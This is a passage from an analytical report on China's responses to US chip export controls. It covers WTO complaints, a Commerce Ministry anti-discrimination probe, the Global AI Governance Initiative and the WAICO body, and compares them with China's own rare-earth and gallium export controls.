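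China broadened the argument the following month in the committee on subsidies. It said that the United States was combining export controls with large subsidies for its own chip factories, and called this "Cold War-like and hegemonic behavior", according to Asia Business Daily's *China Criticizes US Semiconductor Law as "Supply Chain Disruption"*. The law provided about $53 billion, though China put the possible total above $110 billion. Subsidising its own chipmakers while restricting sales to a competitor makes Washington look as if it has commercial aims. But the United States can say that it wants both to secure its own supply and to limit China's because chips matter to its armed forces.

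The ministry's 2024 report on US compliance with WTO rules, its second, included export controls with tariffs and subsidies in a broad criticism of US trade policy. The ministry borrowed the format from USTR, which has reported to Congress on China's compliance every year since 2002. Each report is one party's case against the other, and neither has legal effect.

### The anti-discrimination investigation

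In September 2025 the ministry tried a procedure that could lead to penalties without going through the WTO. On the 13th it said it had opened an "anti-discrimination investigation" into US chip measures under Articles 7, 36 and 37 of China's Foreign Trade Law. Article 7 allows China to take corresponding measures against a country that imposes discriminatory trade restrictions on it. Articles 36 and 37 let the ministry investigate through methods such as questionnaires, hearings and site visits.

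The official notice, reprinted in Huanqiu's *商务部:就美国对华集成电路领域相关措施发起反歧视立案调查* (2025), opens an anti-discrimination investigation into US tariffs on Chinese chips since 2018, the export rules of October 2022, October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025, the conditions attached to American chip subsidies, and the Huawei guidance. The ministry allowed three months for the investigation, with a possible extension, and gave Washington 30 days to ask for talks.

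The investigation's timing suggests that bargaining was one of its purposes. Fortune's *China starts probes targeting US semiconductor sector* (2025) reported that the ministry opened it just before trade talks, together with an anti-dumping case against certain American analogue chips, the kind Texas Instruments sells. The United States had added more Chinese organisations to the Entity List the day before. Lan (2025) called the investigation a "reciprocal countermeasure" in *Probe into U.S. practices aims for fairness*, a column in the state magazine Beijing Review.

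The threat was credible because China had used the procedure once before. *商务部双轨反制出击，对美芯片产业启动反倾销与反歧视调查* (蒋, 熊 and colleagues, 2025), written by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describes how the ministry began investigating Canada's tariffs on Chinese electric cars, steel and aluminium in September 2024. In March 2025 the ministry found them discriminatory, and China put tariffs of 100% on Canadian rapeseed oil, oil cakes and peas, and 25% on pork and seafood. The ministry had asked whether Canada aimed its policy at China, gave Chinese companies a proper hearing, and applied the tariffs only to Chinese goods. The US chip controls would easily fail a similar test, because the first rule singled out China and the Bureau brought it into force without the usual comment period.

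Yet no ruling appears to have followed. The investigation's normal term ended in December 2025, and its entry in Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), a database of trade measures, lists no implementation or revocation date. A US official told the news service quoted by SupplyChainBrain (2025) that, as part of the truce, China agreed to end its antitrust and anti-dumping investigations into US chip companies. That promise does not clearly cover the anti-discrimination investigation, which concerns government measures rather than companies. China may have let it lapse or be keeping it for later. The Han Kun lawyers had expected the evidence to support a future list of countermeasures on chips, or another WTO complaint.

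Lan also says the investigation upholds the authority of international trade rules. That is hard to accept, because the ministry makes the accusation, gathers the evidence and decides the case, so any retaliation would lack the WTO's authorisation. The procedure closely resembles Section 301, the American law under which USTR investigated China and the United States then imposed tariffs. The ministry puts those tariffs first on its list of discriminatory measures.

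### Warnings to companies

Some of the protests are addressed to companies. The day after the US issued its December 2024 rule, four Chinese industry associations told their members to reconsider buying American chips. *Four Chinese Industry Associations Issue Statements Condemning U.S. Sanctions* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the statements as a sign of what China's leadership thinks, noting that the Communist Party controls such associations.

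In May 2025 the ministry warned that anyone who carried out the Huawei guidance, or helped to, might be violating China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* explains that officials can summon a company that does so and order it to change course, and that the Chinese firm it has harmed can sue for damages. A multinational that stopped buying Ascend chips to stay on good terms with Washington could therefore face legal action in China. Unlike the European Union's equivalent, the Chinese law has no waiver procedure.

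Enforcement had been very rare, though. The only publicly known case under this part of the law concerned a European company that refused to pay almost 100 million yuan to a Chinese supplier after the United States sanctioned the supplier. The supplier sued in China, and the European company paid after obtaining an American licence, so even this success for Chinese law depended on US permission.

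In 2026 China issued its first formal order forbidding compliance with particular US sanctions, under a related set of rules from 2021. The order protects five Chinese refineries that Washington accuses of trading with Iran, according to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026). China could issue a similar order about chips, but it would be of limited use, because China can punish a company for refusing to deal with a Chinese refinery but would struggle to make Nvidia or TSMC deliver a chip against US government orders.

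### Which rules changed, and why

The best evidence that a protest worked is the change to the Bureau's announcement of its Huawei guidance. China objected publicly and privately, and within days the Bureau had removed the words "anywhere in the world" and was warning only of the "risk" of using the chips. But Washington had other reasons to retreat, because the tariff deal was only days old and the original wording may have gone further than American lawyers were comfortable with. The change was also small, since the guidance behind the announcement stayed the same, as the ministry complained.

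China probably had little to do with the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, although the withdrawal looks like a bigger success. US companies had attacked the rule before it appeared. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, predicted that it would hand most of the world market for AI chips to Chinese competitors, and Nvidia called it misguided. The ministry relied on these objections in its own protest. Lobbying by industry and complaints from allied governments explain the decision better than a concession to China does. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) dates the start of the withdrawal to 13 May 2025, just after the Geneva talks, but the Bureau released the Huawei guidance at the same time, which it would have been unlikely to do if it were trying to please Beijing.

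Lobbying does not always succeed either. In October 2023 the Biden administration tightened controls despite objections from both the chip industry and the Chinese government. In 2025 the industry made much the same arguments to President Trump, who was more willing to treat chips as something to sell.

China's leverage was clearer in the summer of 2025. That spring the US government had imposed several new restrictions by writing to individual companies, which requires no published rule. After talks in London in early June, where China's control of rare earths gave it a strong position, Washington gradually lifted these restrictions and then agreed to license Nvidia's H20 chip, according to *米中協議の概要(8 月中旬~9 月中旬、マドリッド会合)* (2025), a summary by CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises exporters. Nvidia had also lobbied hard for the H20, so Chinese leverage was not the only cause of that decision.

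After the United States relaxed its restrictions on the H20, China's internet regulator said at the end of July that the chip had serious security problems. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from using it. The H20 was deliberately weakened, and China may have wanted to protect demand for domestic chips. Still, the episode suggests that the government objected to the restrictions but did not particularly want the chips it could get when they were relaxed.

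The clearest case is the rule on companies at least half owned by listed firms, which China got suspended because it had something comparable to give up. The rule affected about 20,000 Chinese companies, according to Caixin Global (2025). Ten days after the United States announced it, China announced sweeping new export controls of its own. The ministry's account of the Kuala Lumpur talks reports the suspensions of both measures in the same paragraph. In Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025), the ministry praised the American pause and said talks would continue on what should follow it.

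The truce is probably also one reason the United States held back on tariffs. In December 2025 USTR concluded that China's support for its chip industry was unfair, but it put off any additional tariffs until at least mid-2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Holds Off on New Chinese Chip Tariffs Amid Trump-Xi Truce* (2025).

The cause of the H200 approval is harder to identify. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had suggested in November 2025 that even Blackwell chips might be sold to China in a year or two, once Nvidia had several better products. By that reasoning, a chip becomes exportable as it ages, regardless of China's protests. Nvidia wanted the sales, and the US government wanted its share of the proceeds. Chinese pressure may have made the administration more willing to agree, but the protests had by then gone on for three years without any such result.

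The core of the system is still in place. The United States has revised the rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024 but not withdrawn them, and it has never accepted China's argument that they misuse national security. In November 2026, China threatened countermeasures just before Trump and Xi were due to meet, as Stanciuc pointed out. The threat did not delay the remote-access rule or lead the two leaders to settle the dispute. China does not appear to have carried it out by early December, and may be waiting to see what the United States offers before the truce expires in January.

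## What does the Global AI Governance Initiative say about access to chips?

The Global AI Governance Initiative (the Initiative) does not mention chips, semiconductors or computing power. Its closest phrase is "the global AI supply chain", so readers have to infer China's position on chips from more general language. Xi Jinping announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. Unlike China's protests and its WTO complaint, which respond to particular American rules, the Initiative proposes general principles for AI, and a few of them concern who may have the means to build it.

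### The English and Chinese texts

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023, official English version) contains eleven suggestions, mostly on safety, ethics, privacy and help for developing countries. In the fourth, which covers access, China declares that all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system, and calls for open-source AI, which anyone may download and adapt. China also opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

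China names no country here, but its officials soon made the target fairly clear. At a Beijing seminar in November 2023, they presented the Initiative as an objection to certain countries' monopolies and unilateral restrictions, according to Global Times' *China-proposed Global AI Governance Initiative receives positive feedback* (2023).

The Chinese text is narrower than the English in one respect. It opposes "maliciously" (*eyi*) obstructing other countries' AI and "maliciously" cutting off the supply chain, while the English text omits the word both times. Both versions appear in China's submission to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (China, 2025). A government that restricts exports for sincere security reasons could therefore claim to comply with the Chinese wording. That would help the United States, and also China, which restricts some of its own exports.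 The translators may only have wanted a milder tone, but the omission makes the prohibition broader. Most foreign governments will have read the English version, since the UN circulated it at the request of China's ambassador in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023).

Nothing in the Initiative obliges a country to sell chips, and a right to develop AI is different from a right to buy them. China asks suppliers of AI products and services, once they have decided to sell, to respect the sovereignty and obey the laws of the countries they supply. This request fits badly with the American terms for the H200, which restrict whom the buyer may serve. A buyer could probably meet those terms without breaking Chinese law, so they may not contradict the Initiative directly. But China evidently wants the importing country's law to govern AI products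 there, which leaves little room for a supplier to keep control of its chips after the sale.

The Initiative is better evidence of how China sees the chip controls in general than of how it reacted to the October 2023 rule. The United States announced that rule the day before Xi spoke, and China's Commerce Ministry protested against it on 18 October, but China had already used much the same language before then. Huang's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* cites a Foreign Ministry paper from November 2022, a month after the first chip rule, that denounced "malicious obstruction" of other countries' technology. In July 2023 Zhang told the UN Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological hegemony, which Huang takes as a reference to the chip controls. Huang connects the Initiative's timing with Britain's AI Safety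 Summit, which took place two weeks later.

### "Small yard, high fence"

The phrase "small yard, high fence" does not appear in the Initiative in either language. It comes from American debates about export controls, in which reformers had argued for decades for higher fences around fewer goods. Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks popularised the present wording in Foreign Affairs in 2018. They wanted Washington to protect a few important technologies strictly and leave most other exchange with China alone.

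Jake Sullivan adopted the phrase "small yard, high fence" as national security adviser. In October 2022, days after the first chip rule, he said the chokepoints for foundational technologies had to be inside the yard. In April 2023 he called the controls tailored and denied that they were a "technology blockade". Laskai and Sacks had used the phrase to argue for restraint, but Sullivan used it to defend an unusually large extension of export controls.

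China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, warned in March 2024 that a "small yard, high fence" (in Chinese, "high wall") in AI would be a historic mistake. Speaking at a press conference during the annual session of the national legislature, he said it would damage supply chains and make it harder to deal with shared risks, without stopping other countries' progress. He also announced that China would propose a UN resolution on AI capacity-building.

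The phrase "small yard, high fence" is easy to criticize because Washington chose it and the controls have grown to cover memory chips and even sales to Brazil. American officials can answer that most of the additions closed loopholes, such as Chinese companies' use of rented chips. But the metaphor never suited AI chips very well. Almost every industry can use them, so restricting them also restricts a great deal of ordinary business.

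### The argument and its weak points

Chinese officials seldom set their argument out in order. Put together from the Initiative and later statements, it has four steps:

1. Every country has an equal right to develop and use AI.
2. AI is a good that the whole world shares.
3. The chip controls deny some countries their equal right.
4. The controls are therefore illegitimate, whatever American law permits.

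No treaty creates the equal right to AI that China asserts, and a right to do something does not normally oblige others to supply the means. China would need something like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits its members to facilitate the exchange of equipment. In return, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. China offers no comparable bargain for AI. Its case is stronger if it claims only equal treatment, meaning that the United States should sell China whatever chips it sells to others, on the same terms. This is close to its most-favoured-nation claim at the WTO.

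China has also limited its own residents' access to open AI models. ChinaTalk's editors, who published Huang's article in their newsletter, thought the call for open-source AI was awkward because China's internet regulator had recently blocked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models.

The idea of a shared good is more plausible for software than for chips. In the English version of an action plan published in July 2025, China describes AI as "an international public good", while the Chinese version claims only that AI can be one. Economists use the term for things that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily withhold. An open-source model comes fairly close, since people can copy it for almost nothing. According to the Xinhua report *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (李, 2026), users have downloaded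 Chinese open models more than 10 billion times. But an H200 chip that goes to Shanghai can't also be installed in Jakarta, and manufacturers can't make enough of the memory that AI chips need, so somebody has to decide who gets the chips. Nvidia currently does so within Washington's limits, and China has not proposed another method.

It is also debatable whether the controls deny China its right to develop and use AI. The same Xinhua report calls China a global leader in AI, with more than 6,200 AI companies, and since January 2026 the United States has been willing to license H200s for some of them. A country in that position can clearly do both. China would reply that the right is an equal one, and that its companies face worse terms even when they succeed. That seems correct, but China can then complain of discrimination more convincingly than of exclusion.

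Even if the controls deny an equal right, they are not necessarily illegitimate, because China itself accepts exceptions. In the Initiative, it calls on countries to stop terrorists and criminal groups from misusing AI. In the 2025 plan, it asks for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources", which implies that governments may hold back sensitive ones. The Chinese text contains the same qualification, and neither version specifies who decides what is sensitive. The United States would answer that advanced chips are sensitive because armed forces can use them. China would then need to show that the United States has defined "sensitive" wrongly or had no right to define it alone. The dispute therefore returns to the charge of overstretching national security, which the equal right does little to settle.

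Some Chinese officials have suggested that cooperation on AI safety depends on access. At the November 2023 seminar, Liu Bochao of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked how countries could move on to joint governance if barriers and mistrust already affected AI's development. But China did not treat access as a strict condition. Eto notes in *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives* that China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at the British summit that month, then agreed to official talks on AI with the United States. Both came within weeks of the tighter chip limits.

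### From the UN resolution to the 2025 action plan

The General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus on 1 July 2024. Capacity-building here means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need. More than 140 countries co-sponsored the resolution, and the United States supported it. It calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI.

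China could cite the word "non-discriminatory" against the chip controls, but the argument would be weak because the resolution is not binding and the United States is unlikely to have supported a text it thought condemned its own policy. China had backed an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI that March. The two governments could evidently agree on AI at the UN as long as the text left out export controls.

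In its later documents China wrote more about infrastructure and less about restrictions:

| Date | Document | On access | On restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | The Initiative | "Equal rights to develop and use AI" | Opposition to exclusive groups, monopolies and unilateral coercive measures |
| 1 July 2024 | UN resolution on capacity-building | Help for developing countries | A "non-discriminatory business environment" |
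| 4 July 2024 | Shanghai Declaration | "Fair distribution of AI infrastructure" | A call to avoid "technical barriers" |
| 27 September 2024 | AI Capacity-Building Action Plan | Help for poorer countries to "truly access AI" | Nothing |
| 26 July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Faster construction of data centres and computing power | A call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" |

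The Shanghai Declaration, issued at that year's World AI Conference, comes closest to a claim about who should have computing power with its phrase "fair distribution", but it does not suggest who would do the distributing. China did not repeat the phrase in the 2025 plan, where it asked for the "construction and sharing" of infrastructure and for common technical standards for computing power. The plan mentions chips only once, to recommend low-power ones that save energy.

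The 2025 plan also omits the Initiative's criticism of monopolies and coercive measures. China does not appear to have explained the change. It may have wanted support from governments that buy American chips and would rather not take sides. By then it was also negotiating directly with Washington about chips, and had just regained access to the H20.

Many developing countries lack computing power for reasons that have little to do with American export controls. Most run short of money, electricity and engineers before American licensing becomes an obstacle. Fudan University, in Shanghai, argues that gaps in computing power, data and talent make the Global South (broadly, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America) dependent on foreign technology and on rules that others write. That dependence is real, but a government that replaces Nvidia's chips with Huawei's still depends on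 a foreign supplier.

### The new organisation in Shanghai

China proposed a world AI organisation on the day it published the 2025 plan. CGTN (2026) describes the proposal as an answer to the Global South's call to bridge the digital divide. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

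Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, examines the agreement in detail and reports no provision on computing power, chips or export controls. The nearest provisions are general. Members aim to make AI technologies and services more accessible and to create a "non-discriminatory environment" for developing AI. They also plan a platform to match supply with demand among themselves. A member could in principle use it to offer computing power, but Magliveras mentions no duty to do so.

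The agreement also limits WAICO to civilian AI, which makes it easier for governments to join. But the main American concern is military use of civilian chips. Checking for that would require examining military users, which WAICO has no mandate to do.

A compute regime run by suppliers would probably not adopt WAICO's voting rules. Members decide by consensus if they can, and otherwise by two-thirds of those present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of the membership. Magliveras describes no veto or extra vote for countries with advanced technology, so China and Laos would each have one vote. China risks little by accepting this, because WAICO does not seem to have the power to make it share anything. Before the organisation started work, Xinhua assured governments that membership would not place "unnecessary" limits on their AI development or affect their cooperation with others. Members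 can therefore keep buying American chips under the conditions the US sets.

The founding members include Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Magliveras adds South Africa, Kenya, Serbia and most members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November there were 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify, according to Xinhua. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

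The United States has stayed out of WAICO, and Magliveras expects the European Union to do the same because it already has its own AI law. Apart from China, no reported signatory supplies the most advanced chips or the machines that make them, so WAICO's members would have few such chips to share even if they agreed on how to do so. In September 2025 the Trump administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed any attempt by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

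### Xi's speech and the reactions

Xi addressed restrictions again on 17 July, the day after the signing. He urged countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others". In the first phrase, Xi repeated the Commerce Ministry's standard charge. The second suggests that a government should weigh other countries' security along with its own before it restricts a technology, which is hard to reconcile with the "sole discretion" over security that China defended at the WTO in 2019.

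He also warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI" and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. China will set up AI application centres with six regional groups, including ASEAN and the African Union, and give 30 countries an AI weather-warning system. None of these pledges includes chips or general computing power, probably because China is short of advanced chips itself. In *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (富, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news site, John Higgins of the International AI Governance Association suggests that developing countries may want digital infrastructure first, then the capacity to regulate, then skills. The article presents China's pledges as following that order, but they are much stronger on skills than on infrastructure.

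The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand spoke at the same ceremony. According to Xinhua, they praised China's contribution and expressed confidence in WAICO. Guests at an opening ceremony usually say such things, so the signatures are better evidence of support, although signing demands little of a government until it ratifies and starts to pay its annual contribution.

Outside analysts disagree about whether China is working through the UN or bypassing it. China Economic Review, summarising the Chinese business publication Caixin, describes WAICO as a push to shape governance outside the UN system. Chinese officials insist that it supports the UN, and under the agreement members are supposed to promote convergence with the UN's work on AI. That work includes the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, days before the signing. In its 2025 plan, China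 had called for the dialogue to start early. Magliveras thinks the UN's efforts cannot produce binding rules and that WAICO could fill that gap if enough countries ratify the agreement, but considers its future uncertain if they do not.

China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes WAICO and the American approach, which centres on export controls, as diverging paths. The contrast is useful but somewhat misleading, because they hardly compete over the same thing. The United States decides who may buy the best chips, and WAICO does not offer another source of them.

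Eto, a China specialist at the Institute of Geoeconomics in Tokyo, found the Initiative short and lacking in depth in 2023. Eto read it mainly as a bid for developing countries' support, and thought China gained by presenting itself as one of them despite its advanced technology. Huang also saw self-interest in the Initiative, but considered its appeal to equal access powerful and advised Western governments to respond by offering developing countries safe and fair access to AI. The United States has since made access harder for some of the countries China is courting. Its licence requirement of November 2026 covers Brazil and Indonesia, which had both joined WAICO four months earlier.

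## Do China's own export controls undercut its case?

China mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets and electronics, and refines more than 90% of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). It also produces nearly all raw gallium, which manufacturers use in radar and power chips. While condemning American controls on chips, the Chinese government has required licences to export many of these materials since 2023, and for almost a year it banned exports of some of them to the United States.

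### The law behind the controls

The Standing Committee of China's parliament, the National People's Congress, passed the *Export Control Law of China* (2020) while the United States was tightening its restrictions on Huawei. The law, which took effect on 1 December 2020, covers military, nuclear and dual-use items, and anything else related to "national security and interest". Exporters need a licence for listed items, and also for unlisted ones if they know, or should know, that a sale may endanger national security or interest. With approval from the State Council, China's cabinet, officials may ban the export of a controlled item to a particular country, organisation or person.

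Article 48 allows China to act against any country that endangers its security or interests "by abusing export control measures". The English version on the legislature's website calls this response "counter measures". *New export-control lists to protect national interests*, an article on the Shanghai news site Shine, uses "reciprocal measures", which is closer to the Chinese. "Reciprocal" suggests that the response should match the original measure, though the law sets no such limit. China also decides for itself whether another country has abused export controls, without waiting for a tribunal.

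Under Article 49 of the State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024), which took effect on 1 December 2024, the Commerce Ministry may apply Chinese rules to companies abroad that pass on dual-use goods of Chinese origin or dual-use goods made elsewhere with Chinese components or technology. China therefore had the legal basis for its own long-arm jurisdiction almost a year before it used most of these powers.

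### From gallium to rare earths

| Date | Measure | Destinations | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | All | In force |
| 3 December 2024 | Ban on dual-use exports to military users | United States | In force |
| 3 December 2024 | Near-total ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials | United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
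| 4 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | All | In force |
| April 2025 | Ban on dual-use exports to 16 organisations | United States | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| 9 October 2025 | Controls on five more rare earths, foreign-made goods, and battery and processing technology | All | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The ministry announced export licensing for gallium and germanium on 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its licensing rule for chipmaking machines. It banned sales to the United States the day after the American rule of 2 December 2024. According to the text reprinted by Guangxi News (2026), China would "in principle" not permit these exports, and anyone in any country who passed the Chinese goods on to an American buyer would be legally liable.

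In April 2025, China began requiring licences to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. It was responding to tariffs that President Trump had announced two days earlier. Dysprosium and terbium keep magnets working at high temperatures, so makers of electric cars and missiles depend on them. China's exports of rare-earth magnets fell by about three-quarters in May compared with a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it had run short of magnets.

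China's October measures went much further. The most important was MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). From 1 December, companies outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to ship certain magnets, and parts containing them, from one foreign country to another if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value. For example, a Japanese company sending a $100 motor part to Germany would have needed a licence if the Chinese dysprosium in it was worth ten cents. The notice also covered listed items made abroad with Chinese technology for refining rare earths or making magnets. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) calls these China's first extraterritorial controls on foreign-made goods.

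The notice resembled the American chip rules even in its details. The ministry would have considered case by case any export for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or for AI research with potential military uses. China had challenged at the WTO an American rule with much the same chip threshold. The ministry would also, in principle, have refused exports to companies at least half owned by organisations on its control lists. Ten days before the notice, the United States had announced its own 50 percent rule, and the ministry accused it of using that rule to expand its controls "arbitrarily".

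### The truce and what happened when it ran out

The day after the October notices, Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. He and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October. In November the United States lowered some tariffs and paused its 50 percent rule for a year, while China suspended the October controls for a year and, separately, its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. The White House said China had also agreed to issue general licences that would in effect remove the April controls, but China's Commerce Ministry did not mention this in its account of the deal.

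Exporters still needed licences for the seven rare earths, and despite the truce, China added ten American companies to its control list in June 2026. They included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which the US government supports to reduce American dependence on Chinese supplies. The ministry presented this as a response to the United States adding companies to its list of Chinese firms with military links.

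When the year ended in November 2026, both governments extended their suspensions by two months. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) paused the 50 percent rule until 10 January 2027. According to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), China announced on 9 November that its October controls would stay suspended until the same date, as part of a wider suspension of countermeasures while the two sides negotiated a lasting deal. China also extended the relief for the 16 American organisations. Their suppliers may apply for licences but are not guaranteed to get them, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

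The American remote-access rule then gave China a reason to retaliate, which it could have done by letting its suspended ban on gallium, germanium and antimony return on 28 November. Instead, the ministry extended the suspension until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry's own academy, called this "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The extension was a real concession, since China had threatened countermeasures a week earlier, but it is short, so China can still threaten to restore the ban. The ban on sales to American military users stayed in force throughout.

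### How the two systems compare

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | To slow China's military, prevent human rights abuses and keep a technological lead | To protect national security and interests and meet non-proliferation obligations |
| Breadth | Over 3,000 listed items, by China's count | About 900 listed items, by China's count |
| Discrimination by country | Much stricter licensing for China than for most countries | Licences for all destinations, plus bans aimed at the United States |
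| Reach abroad | Foreign goods made with US technology, and chips that foreign data centres use for Chinese customers | Resale of Chinese goods, and foreign goods with Chinese content or technology (largely suspended) |
| Transparency | Published rules with little prior consultation, and some restrictions by private letter | Published rules with optional consultation and no further appeal after an administrative review |
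| Legal defence | The WTO's security exception, which it calls self-judging | General appeals to security and non-proliferation, so far untested at the WTO |

The two governments define the purposes of their export controls about equally broadly. Chinese law treats an item as dual-use if it could help increase "military potential", and under the October notice the ministry would in principle have refused exports for that purpose. This is close to the idea of "war potential" that Czechoslovakia attacked in 1949. China also protects its national "interest" alongside its security, and "interest" could easily include commercial advantage.

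The difference in the number of items matters less than the ministry suggests. A short list can do great damage if it includes something that factories cannot replace, as Ford found. But the American controls restrict more kinds of technology, and they deliberately restrict civilian buyers in China, whereas China says it will license civilian buyers everywhere.

The University of Cologne's *China's Export Control of Dual-Use Items* (2026) traces China's rules on foreign-made goods to the US rules on minimum content and foreign direct products, while noting that China adapted them to its own security interests and non-proliferation duties. The ministry points out that the lowest US content threshold is 0%, which is stricter than China's 0.1%, but that threshold applies only to some products, and the usual one is 25%. In practice, US controls now reach further because China has suspended most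 of its rules on foreign-made goods. US controls also apply to foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers, and China has no equivalent for computing power.

China's transparency complaints at the WTO, about public comment and appeals, apply fairly well to its own system. Under the Chinese regulation, officials may consult industry but do not have to. They normally have 45 working days to decide on a licence, but time spent consulting experts or checking the buyer does not count, and there is no limit if the cabinet must approve the export. An exporter who is refused can ask for an administrative review, but the result is final.

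China also requires foreign buyers to cooperate when its officials check how they use controlled goods, and may put them on a watchlist if they do not. Yet the same regulation forbids Chinese companies from accepting such checks by foreign governments without the ministry's consent. This rule is not unreasonable in itself, since governments often want to supervise inspections on their own territory, but it means China is asking foreign companies to accept checks that its own companies need permission to accept.

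### The rare-earths case of 2014

China has already lost one WTO case over rare earths. In 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan challenged its export taxes and quotas on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. The restrictions had raised prices outside China, so manufacturers could get the metals more cheaply by moving production to China. Suspicion of China's motives was already strong because traders had reported that China unofficially stopped rare-earth shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, though China denied doing so.

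China defended the taxes as protecting people and the environment from mining pollution, and the quotas as conserving a natural resource. It also cited sovereignty over its resources, but did not invoke national security.

The panel rejected these arguments in March 2014. When China joined the WTO, it had promised not to tax exports except for certain listed products, and rare earths were not among them. GATT allows a government to restrict exports for conservation, but only alongside limits on production or consumption at home. The panel found that China had designed the quotas to help its own industry, and that conservation does not entitle a government to control the world market for a resource. The Appellate Body, which was still functioning then, upheld the result that August. China dropped the quotas in January 2015 and the export taxes a few months later.

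China can fairly point out that it complied with the 2014 ruling, which the United States has not done after several of its own defeats. But the case also shows that China understood how a supplier could use an export restriction to favour its own manufacturers. China now justifies its controls on grounds of security instead of conservation. This is more convenient in one respect, because the security exception does not require a government to limit consumption at home. China's conservation defence failed in 2014 because it had not done so.

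### The charge of inconsistency

China has itself committed most of the specific abuses it accuses the United States of. That is a more serious charge than having export controls, which nearly every industrial country has. China calls American rules on foreign-made goods long-arm jurisdiction, but it wrote similar rules for magnets. It objects to unequal treatment, but it banned sales of several minerals to the United States regardless of the buyer. It also says Washington stretches the concept of national security too far, while its own rules restrict goods that might add to another country's military potential.

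China has arguably practised technological hegemony as its own officials define it. Since 2023 it has banned exports of some technology for refining rare earths and making magnets from them, which makes it harder for other countries to build their own industry. It later put MP Materials and USA Rare Earth on its control list. Both companies are trying to end US dependence on Chinese supplies, so restricting them looks very much like what Chinese officials say the United States has done to Huawei.

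Chinese officials give three main replies.

Reciprocity explains the timing of China's controls rather well, but not their scope. China usually acted within days of a foreign restriction, and it suspended its October controls when the United States suspended the 50 percent rule. A ministry spokesman linked the two in October 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). But the April licensing requirements responded to tariffs, whereas Article 48 concerns the abuse of export controls. The April and October measures also applied to companies in countries that had not imposed the American restrictions. General international law permits countermeasures only against the state that acted unlawfully, so even a proven American breach would not justify requiring a Japanese manufacturer to seek Beijing's permission to sell to Germany.

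**China's measures require licences rather than ban exports.** MOFCOM promised in October 2025 that all compliant applications for civilian use could get approval. If China keeps this promise, its system is noticeably milder than the American one, where the default for civilian buyers in China has been refusal. There is some evidence that China has tried to keep it. MOFCOM (2025) confirmed in December that it had approved some general licences for rare earths, which allow repeated shipments.

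However, while the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was in force, it contradicted the promise because it did not exempt civilian buyers. "In principle not permitted" means roughly the same as a presumption of denial. Calling a system licensing also does not help much under trade law, since the 1999 ruling against India treated any discretionary licence as a restriction. The United States could give the same answer, because it has never formally banned chip sales to China, but has required licences and refused most of them.

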